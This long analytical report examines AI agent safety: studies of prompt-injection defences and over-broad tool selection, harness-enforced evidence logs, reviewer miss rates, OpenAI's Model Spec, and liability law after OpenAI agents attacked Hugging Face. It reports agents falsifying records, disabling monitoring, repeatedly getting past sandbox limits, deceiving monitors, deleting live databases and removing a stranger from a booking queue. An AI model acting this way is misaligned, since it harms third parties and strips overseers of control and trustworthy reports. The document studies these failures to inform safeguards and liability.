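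Li and Zhao conclude that "action safety cannot be installed in weights", the numbers a model learns in training. They want a program outside the model to hold the list of granted permissions and check each tool call against it. The program would then allow the call, narrow it or ask a person. They also argue for removing the defences trained into the model, because they think this training makes agents less capable and the outside check makes it unnecessary.

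### What the experiments tested

The argument draws on three studies, and both Li and Zhao are authors of all three.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, after using two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to train them to reject prompt injections. In one test, each prompt contained two harmless exam questions. Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. The trained model had apparently learned to associate attacks with text late in a prompt. Adding a single word common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%.

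In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) then ran models with these defences as agents on 97 everyday tasks, such as checking a bank balance. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models in leading commercial agents. Defended models failed at the first step on 47–77% of tasks, before reading any outside content, compared with about 3% for undefended models. Models trained with SecAlign often replied that they could not use tools that the prompt had just made available. Models trained with StruQ mostly produced tool calls that the harness could not read.

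| Model | Defence | Failed at the first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's version of SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The headline range leaves out Meta's version of SecAlign, which barely reduced the agent's performance, so defence training does not have to make an agent much less capable. Agents also often recovered from a failed first step. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them, only six points fewer than the undefended model. The results for Mistral are much worse and show that careless defence training can make an agent useless.

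The position paper describes an attack that asks an agent to delete user 7731 as part of a "QA test". Li and Zhao write that the undefended model refuses, while the defended one "executes the deletion, and does so 78% of the time across such attacks". The underlying study supports a narrower claim. The deletion is a single example, and 78% is the rate at which Llama 3 with StruQ complied with a category of manipulative prompts, compared with 22% for the undefended model.

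Those prompts also came from a set of 289 attacks that the researchers had selected for difficulty. They chose 160 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not, and the other 129 because those attacks had got past several defences. A defended model was bound to do badly on it. *The Autonomy Tax* acknowledges that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often.

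Another problem with the deletion example is that the position paper describes the request as embedded in retrieved content, while the study presents it as a direct request. StruQ is designed to stop a model from following instructions planted in data, not to make it refuse its user. By Li and Zhao's own definition, whether the deletion is harmful depends on what authority the user had, which the example does not specify.

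The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to current products. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no attacker involved. In one task, each model chose from 20 "skills", written descriptions of a kind of work and its limits. In another, it received a skill's full description and chose the tools to use. The models often chose more access than the work required. They failed on 35.5–52.7% of skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of tool choices. When a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it needed fewer details, every model failed on at least 75% of tool choices.

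These figures probably overstate the danger. The models named tools but did not run them. The scoring also counted a choice as excessive if it included any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, so an unnecessary but harmless tool could count as a failure. Li and Zhao write that models kept to least privilege from start to finish on under 15% of requests, but choosing too little access also counted as a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 chose too few tools in about 26% of cases.

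Even so, the study shows that capable models do not reliably keep to a written limit. This supports enforcing limits outside the model, but it weakens Li and Zhao's explanation that models exceed their authority because nothing in their input specifies it. In the tool task, the model exceeded limits that were stated in its input.

### A contract that also demands proof

Ng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from past incidents. They argue that agent safety should be a "runtime contract" that the harness enforces while the agent works. The preventive half of the contract consists of familiar controls such as sandboxes, permissions and monitors. Under the evidential half, the harness does not accept a task as finished until it has proof.

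For example, if an agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the harness would accept the fix only if the harness's records contained the change to the file, a run of the developers' tests with its result, and a saved version of the code that links the change to that result. Ng and colleagues call these records hard evidence because a program can check them without trusting anything the model wrote. They call the model's own explanation soft evidence.

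To protect the records, each entry eᵢ carries a code, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry would make every later code wrong. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could recompute the codes, so the harness must keep at least the latest code where the agent cannot change it. This matters because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records during the Hugging Face incident.

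Proof of this kind would address a model's failure to report obstacles such as missing files, which most permissions cannot do. Codex now relies on extra instructions to make GPT-6.2 report such obstacles. A harness could instead list every failed file lookup itself, since it already has the results. But the proof is only as reliable as the test behind it. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of plausible fixes on a coding benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests.

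They support their position with three main counts:

| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| 52 publicly reported incidents, from March 2016 to January 2026 | A harness could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11; one was mainly a problem with the model's goals |
| 12 agent systems | Two required evidence before accepting work as complete |
| Titles of 28,560 papers at three major AI conferences, 2023–2025 | About 8 to 12 times as many alignment papers on training as on deployment controls |

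The incident survey, the most persuasive evidence at first sight, relies on the researchers' own judgement of what would have prevented each incident. Almost any harmful action looks preventable in hindsight, because someone can always imagine a permission that would have blocked it. The organisation may already have had a permission system but set it up wrongly, as Amazon says happened with Kiro. The researchers also considered only what a better harness could have done, although a model that stopped to ask might have prevented many of the same incidents, as Anthropic's replays suggest for its own incidents. Ng and colleagues say the survey shows a recurring pattern and does not prove the cause of every incident.

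The audit of 12 systems is more useful to customers. Eleven of the systems capture the output of tools and nine capture changes to files. Most therefore already collect the necessary evidence but don't require it before they accept an agent's claims. Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex both lack such a requirement, according to the audit, which relied on public documentation. The two systems that have one are OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Copilot's check depends largely on tests written by the customer's developers, so it would give little protection to a customer with poor tests.

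The count of papers is an estimate based on keywords in titles. It suggests that researchers at these conferences have given deployment controls little attention, but that doesn't necessarily make those controls better than training. Ng and colleagues note that much of the work on deployment controls appears in product documentation and technical reports rather than in conference papers.

### Where the argument goes too far

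Li and Zhao are right that nobody can judge a tool call from its text alone. But a model chooses its action after reading a prompt, and the harness can put the missing information in that prompt, including what the user has permitted and which text came from the user or from a web page. A model may still ignore this information, but researchers can measure how often that happens and developers can try to reduce it.

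A harness can mark all the text that tools return as untrusted, so nobody has to identify the attacks first, contrary to Li and Zhao's objection. *The Autonomy Tax* reports a test that did this with Meta's defended model. Attack-like phrases appeared in about a quarter of the tasks, yet the model refused nothing and completed 89.7%. Users want an agent to ignore planted text and finish the job, but the study treats the lack of refusals as a lack of defence.

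Current models provide stronger evidence that training can produce resistance to injection. In the Trajectory Labs test, about two of 2,160 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running without a reviewer. A model that had learned only to spot suspicious words would probably have done much worse.

A good score on a fixed set of attacks does not guarantee safety. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research in which attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Customers should therefore expect trained resistance only to make successful attacks rarer, and should still limit what such an attack can do.

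Enforcing a rule outside the model can provide firmer guarantees when the rule is clear. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in a simulated town of AI agents that could steal, fight and set fires. When the software applied a strict rule that rejected such actions before they took effect, it blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. Punishing an agent afterwards did not change its behaviour. The researchers had designed the system they were testing and used only Grok models. They also gave the agents no way to attack the system, so the result does not show how well it would withstand a capable agent looking for a weakness.

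OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after the model got past restrictions that had stopped earlier models. Even in the same sandbox, an agent that accepts a restriction is safer than one that keeps trying to get around it, and that difference comes mainly from training.

A boundary also depends on whoever runs it. In another part of the simulation, one organisation hosted the system that enforced the rules for everyone. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose a shared record that every organisation checks for itself. Most companies use their own agents on their own systems, so they don't need a shared record, but they still have to trust their platform provider to enforce its permissions correctly.

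The hardest problem for Li and Zhao's proposal is deciding what *A* contains. If a user types "Clean up the PR", nobody has written down whether the agent may overwrite shared history. A reviewer outside the model must infer what the user meant, just as the model does. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions, often because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Moving the decision out of the model added a second check but did not supply the missing information about what the user allowed.

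Writing more precise rules helps only up to a point. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the rules for three narrow agents, and the share would probably be lower for a general-purpose agent. Li and Zhao list two open problems: how to specify authority for open-ended tasks, and how that authority should pass from an agent to its helpers. Until someone solves these problems, Li and Zhao's outside check has nothing to compare an action with.

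### The labs' case for trained judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic both use controls outside the model, but they also want the model to behave well where no written rule applies. OpenAI gives its reasons in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, argues that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI adds that this matters more as models take more consequential actions.

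Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's warnings about two opposite mistakes. A model that only obeys the letter of its instructions is of little help in situations nobody foresaw, while one that acts on its own guess about a person's true wishes replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user.

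For the agent asked to demonstrate account deletion, this would mean mentioning that 7731 is a real customer and offering to use a test account. That is much closer to Li and Zhao's idea of restraint than to refusal, so their criticism of refusal training does not apply to everything the labs now do. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo a user's edits, which teaches the model to respect someone's authority and has little to do with harmful text.

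The new Spec also covers situations that a permission system would struggle to describe. It bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and it requires them to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Anthropic's models broke into real companies partly because they wrongly decided their surroundings were simulated, so the second rule addresses a known cause of harm.

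Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, relies even more on the model's own character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An agent trained to have a careful character might hesitate before causing an unfamiliar kind of damage that no rule covers. But a customer cannot inspect a model's character the way an administrator can inspect a list of permissions.

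A written principle also has no effect until training makes the model follow it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites Reuters. Mowshowitz says many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI has moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override. Companies that sell models have a commercial reason to trust trained judgment. The Spec sets out OpenAI's goals but does not show how often its models meet them.

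### Which claims survive

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text of a tool call does not show whether it is safe | Survives |
| Tests that count only refusals can miss excessive access | Survives |
| Safety training can make an agent worse | Survives for some small models; there is little evidence about current ones |
| Training cannot teach a model to act safely | Fails as a claim of impossibility; survives as a warning that training offers no guarantee |
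| Something outside the model should enforce limits | Survives wherever someone can state the limit precisely |
| A harness would have prevented most past incidents | Plausible but unproven |
| Developers can remove defences from the model once outside checks exist | Fails while those checks still miss dangerous actions |

The last claim matters most to anyone choosing a model. Suppose a well-trained agent attempts an overeager action once in every 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer misses 17% of those attempts. Over 100,000 tasks, 17 would get through. If a worse-trained agent made ten times as many attempts, the same reviewer would let through 170. A fixed permission rule would block both agents equally well, but only from actions someone had thought to forbid. For other actions, the customer still depends partly on how often the model attempts something it shouldn't.

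## Who is liable: contracts, statutes and lawsuits

When an agent's training and its harness both fail, the owner of the damaged system usually bears the loss first. How much the owner can recover from others depends on contracts, statutes and courts that have heard few such cases. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss?* explains that only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages, so someone other than the agent has to answer for what it did.

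### What the standard contracts promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each publish standard terms for business customers. Their 2025 versions agree on the main points, though the companies revise these terms often and large customers can negotiate their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic make the customer responsible for judging whether a model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Output presumably includes an agent's tool calls, so a retailer whose agent sent 39 unwanted refunds would have trouble showing that the lab had breached its contract.

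Even if a customer has a valid claim, all three companies normally cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A business that spends $2,400 a year on an agent can usually recover no more than $2,400, however much damage the agent does. Suppliers have a fair reason for this cap, since they cannot know whether a customer who pays $2,400 will connect the agent to a recipe collection or a payroll system.

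The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay if a third party sues. The suppliers' indemnities cover claims that their products infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright, but not a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person. Customers also indemnify suppliers. OpenAI's terms require customers to cover claims about applications they build on its models, so if an agent that a company built harmed a third party, the company might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own.

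OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features, and Microsoft's requires customers to keep certain protections in place. A customer that switches off a filter may therefore lose its indemnity, which covers only intellectual property claims.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. A "provider" develops or commissions an AI system or model and markets it under its own name. The provider of an agent may be the model developer, the platform provider or a business that builds its own agent. A "deployer" uses an AI system for professional purposes.

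The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must manage the system's risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. Most coding and shopping agents are not high-risk, so few of these duties apply to them.

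A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. If a company buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the agent high-risk, and the company takes on the provider's duties. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must then cooperate and share technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. On platforms that let any employee build an agent, one person in the hiring department could make the company a provider without knowing it.

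Model developers have separate duties, which began to apply on August 2, 2025. They must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. AIhub says the package has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. On that timetable, the company ranking job applicants has about another year to prepare.

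Authorities can fine companies that break the Act, but it gives their victims no right to compensation.

### Product liability in Europe and the gap for business data

People harmed by an AI agent may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A manufacturer cannot use its contract to avoid this liability. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update substantially changes it.

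The directive covers destroyed data only for individuals, and only if they do not use the data professionally. If a defective agent wipes a student's family photographs, for example, the student could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive would not cover a company's lost customer records. Even partly professional use excludes the data, so a self-employed designer who keeps private and client files together could not claim either.

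Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for both businesses and individuals to prove a company's fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, and notes that recent incidents have extended the debate to harm during testing. For now, European businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national laws about fault.

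### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to model developers, platform providers and deployers. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) treats it as one of several signs that the people and companies behind an agent are generally accountable for what it does.

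AB 316 does not make those companies automatically liable. A claimant still needs a legal basis, and a defendant can dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another company. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could therefore argue about whose token, instructions or backups were at fault.

It is also unclear how courts should divide liability when several developers' agents work together. Srinivasan (2026) points out that agents can combine in ways no person directly authorised. She asks lawmakers to specify how developers would share liability, and calls for identity standards that link each agent to its developer, because even perfect logs are of little use if nobody knows whose agent acted.

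### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, generally an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and the BBC, adds that he also alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

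The state's central complaint, quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), is that OpenAI developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". This implies a duty to protect outsiders even while a model is experimental. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's own disclosures may support the claim of foreseeability, since staff noticed models reaching the internet weeks before the attack.

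Bonta's allegations concern both the model and the controls around it. Boone quotes him as saying that OpenAI trained models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the court accepts both sets of allegations, OpenAI could not satisfy it just by repairing a sandbox.

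Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky, and to impose civil penalties. These remedies would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. That comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that it followed normal industry practice, but a court can find that a whole industry takes too little care. Improvements after the attack may affect what the court orders, but they do not show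 that the earlier precautions were adequate.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over alleged harms to ChatGPT users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the suit's claims. Strict liability would not require proof that OpenAI was careless. California's nuisance claim is a less familiar response to a cyberattack, so its outcome could affect how other states respond to agents that harm outsiders.

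### Proposals in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Lawsuits can deter companies only if courts are willing to hold them liable.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not help a customer whose agent deletes the customer's data, depending on who counts as a third party.

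Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could adopt stronger protections. It is not yet law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

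Other members of Congress have proposed different ways to allocate liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

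### A small firm loses its database

Suppose a surveying firm in California pays $2,400 a year for a coding agent. The platform provider uses another company's model. An employee asks the agent to clear out a test database, but the agent finds a password for the live database in an old file and deletes the live database instead. The firm has no backup. It spends $30,000 rebuilding its records and loses $60,000 worth of work.

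The firm has a contract with the platform provider but not with the model developer. To win a claim under that contract, the firm must show that the provider broke a promise, such as a promise that the agent would always ask before deleting a database. Even if it won, terms like those of the large suppliers would exclude compensation for the lost work and cap its $30,000 claim at $2,400.

A negligence claim does not require a contract. The firm would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The claim would probably add little against the platform provider, because contractual liability caps usually cover negligence too. Courts may refuse to enforce those caps if a company was grossly negligent or caused harm deliberately. The claim could be worth more against the model developer, especially if the developer's tests had shown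 that the model often deleted the wrong things.

The firm's negligence claim could still fail, because many American courts reject such claims for purely financial losses, without injury or property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. If the claim survived, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the developer could blame the firm for leaving a live password in an old file and keeping no backup. If a jury put 40% of the blame on the firm, its $90,000 claim would fall to $54,000.

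Both sides would need good records. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that responsibility for what a consumer's agent does will probably depend partly on the authority the consumer gave it and the confirmations in its workflow. Similarly, the firm's case here would be stronger if logs showed that the employee named only the test database, and weaker if they showed that someone approved the deletion.

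In the US, a product liability claim faces many of the same obstacles as a negligence claim, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. If the firm were in France, the EU directive would not help either, because the claimant is a company and the data is used for professional purposes.

| Claim | Against the platform provider | Against the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | At most $2,400, if it broke a promise | Nothing, because there is no contract |
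| Negligence | Probably capped at $2,400 | Perhaps $54,000, if the court accepts a claim for lost data and puts 40% of the blame on the firm |
| US product liability | Uncertain, and probably capped | Uncertain |
| EU directive, for a firm in Europe | Nothing | Nothing |

The firm would therefore probably bear most of the loss itself. If the missing records delayed a client's building project, the client could also sue the firm for breach of contract. The supplier's cap would also apply to that cost, so the firm could not easily pass it on.

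### Should developers or deployers pay?

In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask who is best able to prevent a harm and what reasonable care requires. The answers depend on whether the harm came from a model that tends to delete things or from a password that gives access to everything.

The case for holding developers liable is strongest where they know about a fault and can correct it. OpenAI, for example, could train its Codex models not to undo users' edits, which no customer could have done. One correction by a developer also protects every customer; without it, thousands of deployers would each have to find and block the same behaviour. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The SAFE AI Act would partly fill these gaps.

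One objection is that a developer does not know what each agent can reach. It can teach a model to be careful with databases, but it cannot find the surveying firm's old password or make the firm keep a backup. The RISE Act would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models, leaving more of the risk with users. But disclosure does not always help users prevent errors. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* notes that lawyers, doctors and financial advisers are already taking on liability for AI mistakes they may not be equipped to detect.

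Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are prominent advocates of holding deployers liable. In a passage Willison quotes, they call AI agents "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". If companies could escape liability by replacing employees with AI, they would have a reason to do it even when the AI did worse work. A company also chooses an agent's job and the systems the agent can use, much as it does for an employee.

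A German court ruled against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. Schneier and Sanders welcome that rejection in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). But Google both built and deployed the system, so the ruling offers little help in dividing blame between a model developer and its customer.

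Lawyers disagree about whether the comparison between AI agents and employees works. An employer can be vicariously liable, meaning liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* argues that vicarious liability requires a human agent or employee who is primarily responsible, and there may be no such person when an AI acts autonomously. Ayres and Balkin (2024) avoid this difficulty by treating the people and companies that use AI as the responsible parties. Because AI agents lack intentions, Ayres and Balkin would judge the conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

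Developers can still be held liable under that solution. In a 2024 article for Oxford Law Blogs, Ayres and Balkin say the law should hold the people who design AI accountable, among others. The law firm Jones Walker describes a similar proposal by Gervais and Nay, who would let courts attribute an AI system's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users without treating the system as a legal person. A tort framework in *Acting with AI* (2026) likewise starts from the interaction between the user, the developer and the agent, since each can affect the outcome.

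Sharing liability fits the way these products work, but someone still has to divide the bill. Srinivasan offers three options for cases in which several developers' agents combine. Suppose two agents cause a loss of $50,000, and a court puts 60% of the fault on one developer and 40% on the other:

- With joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $50,000 from either developer, which can then try to recover the other's share.
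- With proportional fault, the victim collects $30,000 from one and $20,000 from the other, and loses the smaller amount if that developer is bankrupt.
- With a rebuttable presumption, the developer of the agent that directed the work is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise.

The same rules could divide a loss between a developer and a deployer. Joint liability gives outsiders the best protection, because they can be paid without first finding out which layer failed. It can also make a wealthy developer pay for harm caused by a careless customer that has no money.

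Liability may also depend on how dangerous the agent is. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares agents to canines, which range from Pomeranians to wolves. The law has often treated such animals differently, holding the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. Applied to AI, this could mean ordinary negligence rules for an agent that schedules meetings and strict liability for one that can break into other companies' systems. This distinction may be hard to apply because the same model may do both, depending on its tools and permissions.

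### How liability affects the safeguards companies build

A cap on liability can make a worthwhile improvement unprofitable for the developer. Suppose a $2 million improvement to a model would prevent 100 deletions a year, each costing a customer $90,000. Customers would save $9 million in the first year, but if each can claim only $2,400, the developer would save at most $240,000 in compensation that year. The developer might still make the improvement to protect its reputation. Replit and Railway both changed their defaults after customers publicised deletions.

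Making developers pay for every loss would give customers too little reason to be careful. If the surveying firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $90,000, its expected annual loss is $900, so a $500 backup that prevents nearly all of that loss is worth buying. If the developer always paid, the firm would save nothing by buying the backup. Reducing compensation when the customer was careless preserves some of the incentive.

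Liability also affects whether companies restrict the model or the harness. A liable developer would probably train its model to stop and ask more often. If it also sold the platform, it could make safe settings harder to turn off. Either change might frustrate customers with low-risk work. A liable deployer would have more reason to narrow permissions and keep backups, but it could improve the model only by switching suppliers. It would struggle to choose a safer supplier because so few publish test results for their agents.

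O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose "Law-Following AIs", agents designed to obey the law. They argue that earlier scholars, who imagined programmers turning laws into fixed code, underestimated how well AI can reason about laws written in ordinary language. Such an agent should refuse to break into another company's systems, even if nobody has written a rule against it. Such an agent would help the surveying firm less, because an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake may not recognise that it is doing anything unlawful.

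Companies might instead stop offering some agents. In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier and Sanders accept that AI lawyers and doctors may be unprofitable if companies are liable for what these systems say and do. They see no reason for the law to accommodate fundamentally untrustworthy systems. But a company may also withdraw a useful agent because it cannot predict how much a court would make it pay. Clearer rules about which precautions each party must take would reduce that risk and help a small firm know what to set up before giving an agent its database password.

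## Who checks the whole system: system cards, outside evaluators and certificates

Before buying an agent, a company can usually get the developer's published test results for the model and the platform provider's information security certificates. The company then connects the model and platform to its own tools, data and permissions, and often nobody has tested that combination.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked a personal agent, which ran on Claude through software called OpenClaw, whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym-class waiting list. The agent got around the booking system's limits and removed the person at the front of the queue. He told it to reverse this, but it could not restore the booking. Anthropic can't test Claude against every gym's software, and a gym has little reason to test its software against Claude, so the combination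 went untested until a customer used it.

### A model update under an unchanged harness

Suppose a wholesaler's agent pays supplier invoices. A fixed rule lets it pay up to $2,000 without approval if the invoice matches the purchase order. The agent can also correct purchase orders, because deliveries often arrive short. About 400 invoices a month do not match. The agent refers 98% of these to a clerk. For the other 2%, about 8 a month, it changes the purchase order instead.

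The platform provider then switches to a newer model that is better at finishing tasks without help. The new model alters the order in 15% of cases, so the agent now pays 60 mismatched invoices a month that a clerk should have seen.

Every part of the harness still works. The rule finds a match, and the log records each edit. The new model's system card may accurately report better results than the old one's. Something similar happened inside OpenAI, when its long-running model kept trying to get past a sandbox where earlier models had stopped trying.

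The wholesaler could catch the change by keeping 100 old mismatched invoices and running them through a copy of the system after each update. It would expect about 2 altered orders from the old model and 15 from the new one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Rarer faults are much harder to find. If an error rose from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 2 in 1,000, the wholesaler would need roughly 23,000 runs on each model to have a good chance of noticing. A developer or a large platform provider might be able to afford that many runs, but few customers could.

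The wholesaler also has to know that the model has changed. On platforms that choose the model automatically, such as HubSpot's, a promise of advance notice and a few weeks on the old version could be more useful to the wholesaler than another certificate.

### What each kind of evidence covers

| | System card | SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Test of the deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
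| Who produces it | Usually the model developer | An outside auditor, paid by the company | The deployer, or a tester it hires |
| What it examines | The model, sometimes inside the developer's own product | The company's controls and procedures | Model, harness, permissions and data together |
| What makes it out of date | A new model version | The end of the audit period or the certificate's term | A change to any of the parts |
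| Would it reveal the invoice problem? | Only if the developer tested something similar | Very unlikely | Yes, if the test included mismatched invoices |

System cards are the best public evidence about a model's dispositions, but their results depend on the test set-up. OpenAI acknowledges that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A customer could compare these details with its own configuration and discount any result that relied on a safeguard it lacks.

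Developers also publish risk reports, which cover more than the model but still omit most customers' problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might act autonomously in ways that make later, much greater harm more likely. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It also excludes harm through customers' use, because only a few customers had the model. Anthropic's August report does address outside use, claiming that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is unlikely there compared with use inside Anthropic. Neither report covers how the wholesaler's agent handles invoices.

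SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accountant examines a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and correct data processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Such a report can give the wholesaler good reason to believe that the platform restricts its staff's access to customer data, but the auditor does not normally measure how often a model edits purchase orders.

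ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to have a system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular review. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful actions, so two certified companies could sell agents that take harmful actions at very different rates. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products, so buyers should read its scope.

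Of the three, only a test of the deployed agent covers the customer's own permissions. Its value depends on which cases the customer thinks to test and how it scores them. The wholesaler should compare the purchase orders before and after each run rather than accept the agent's report, for the same reasons that Ng and colleagues want harnesses to require proof of completion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

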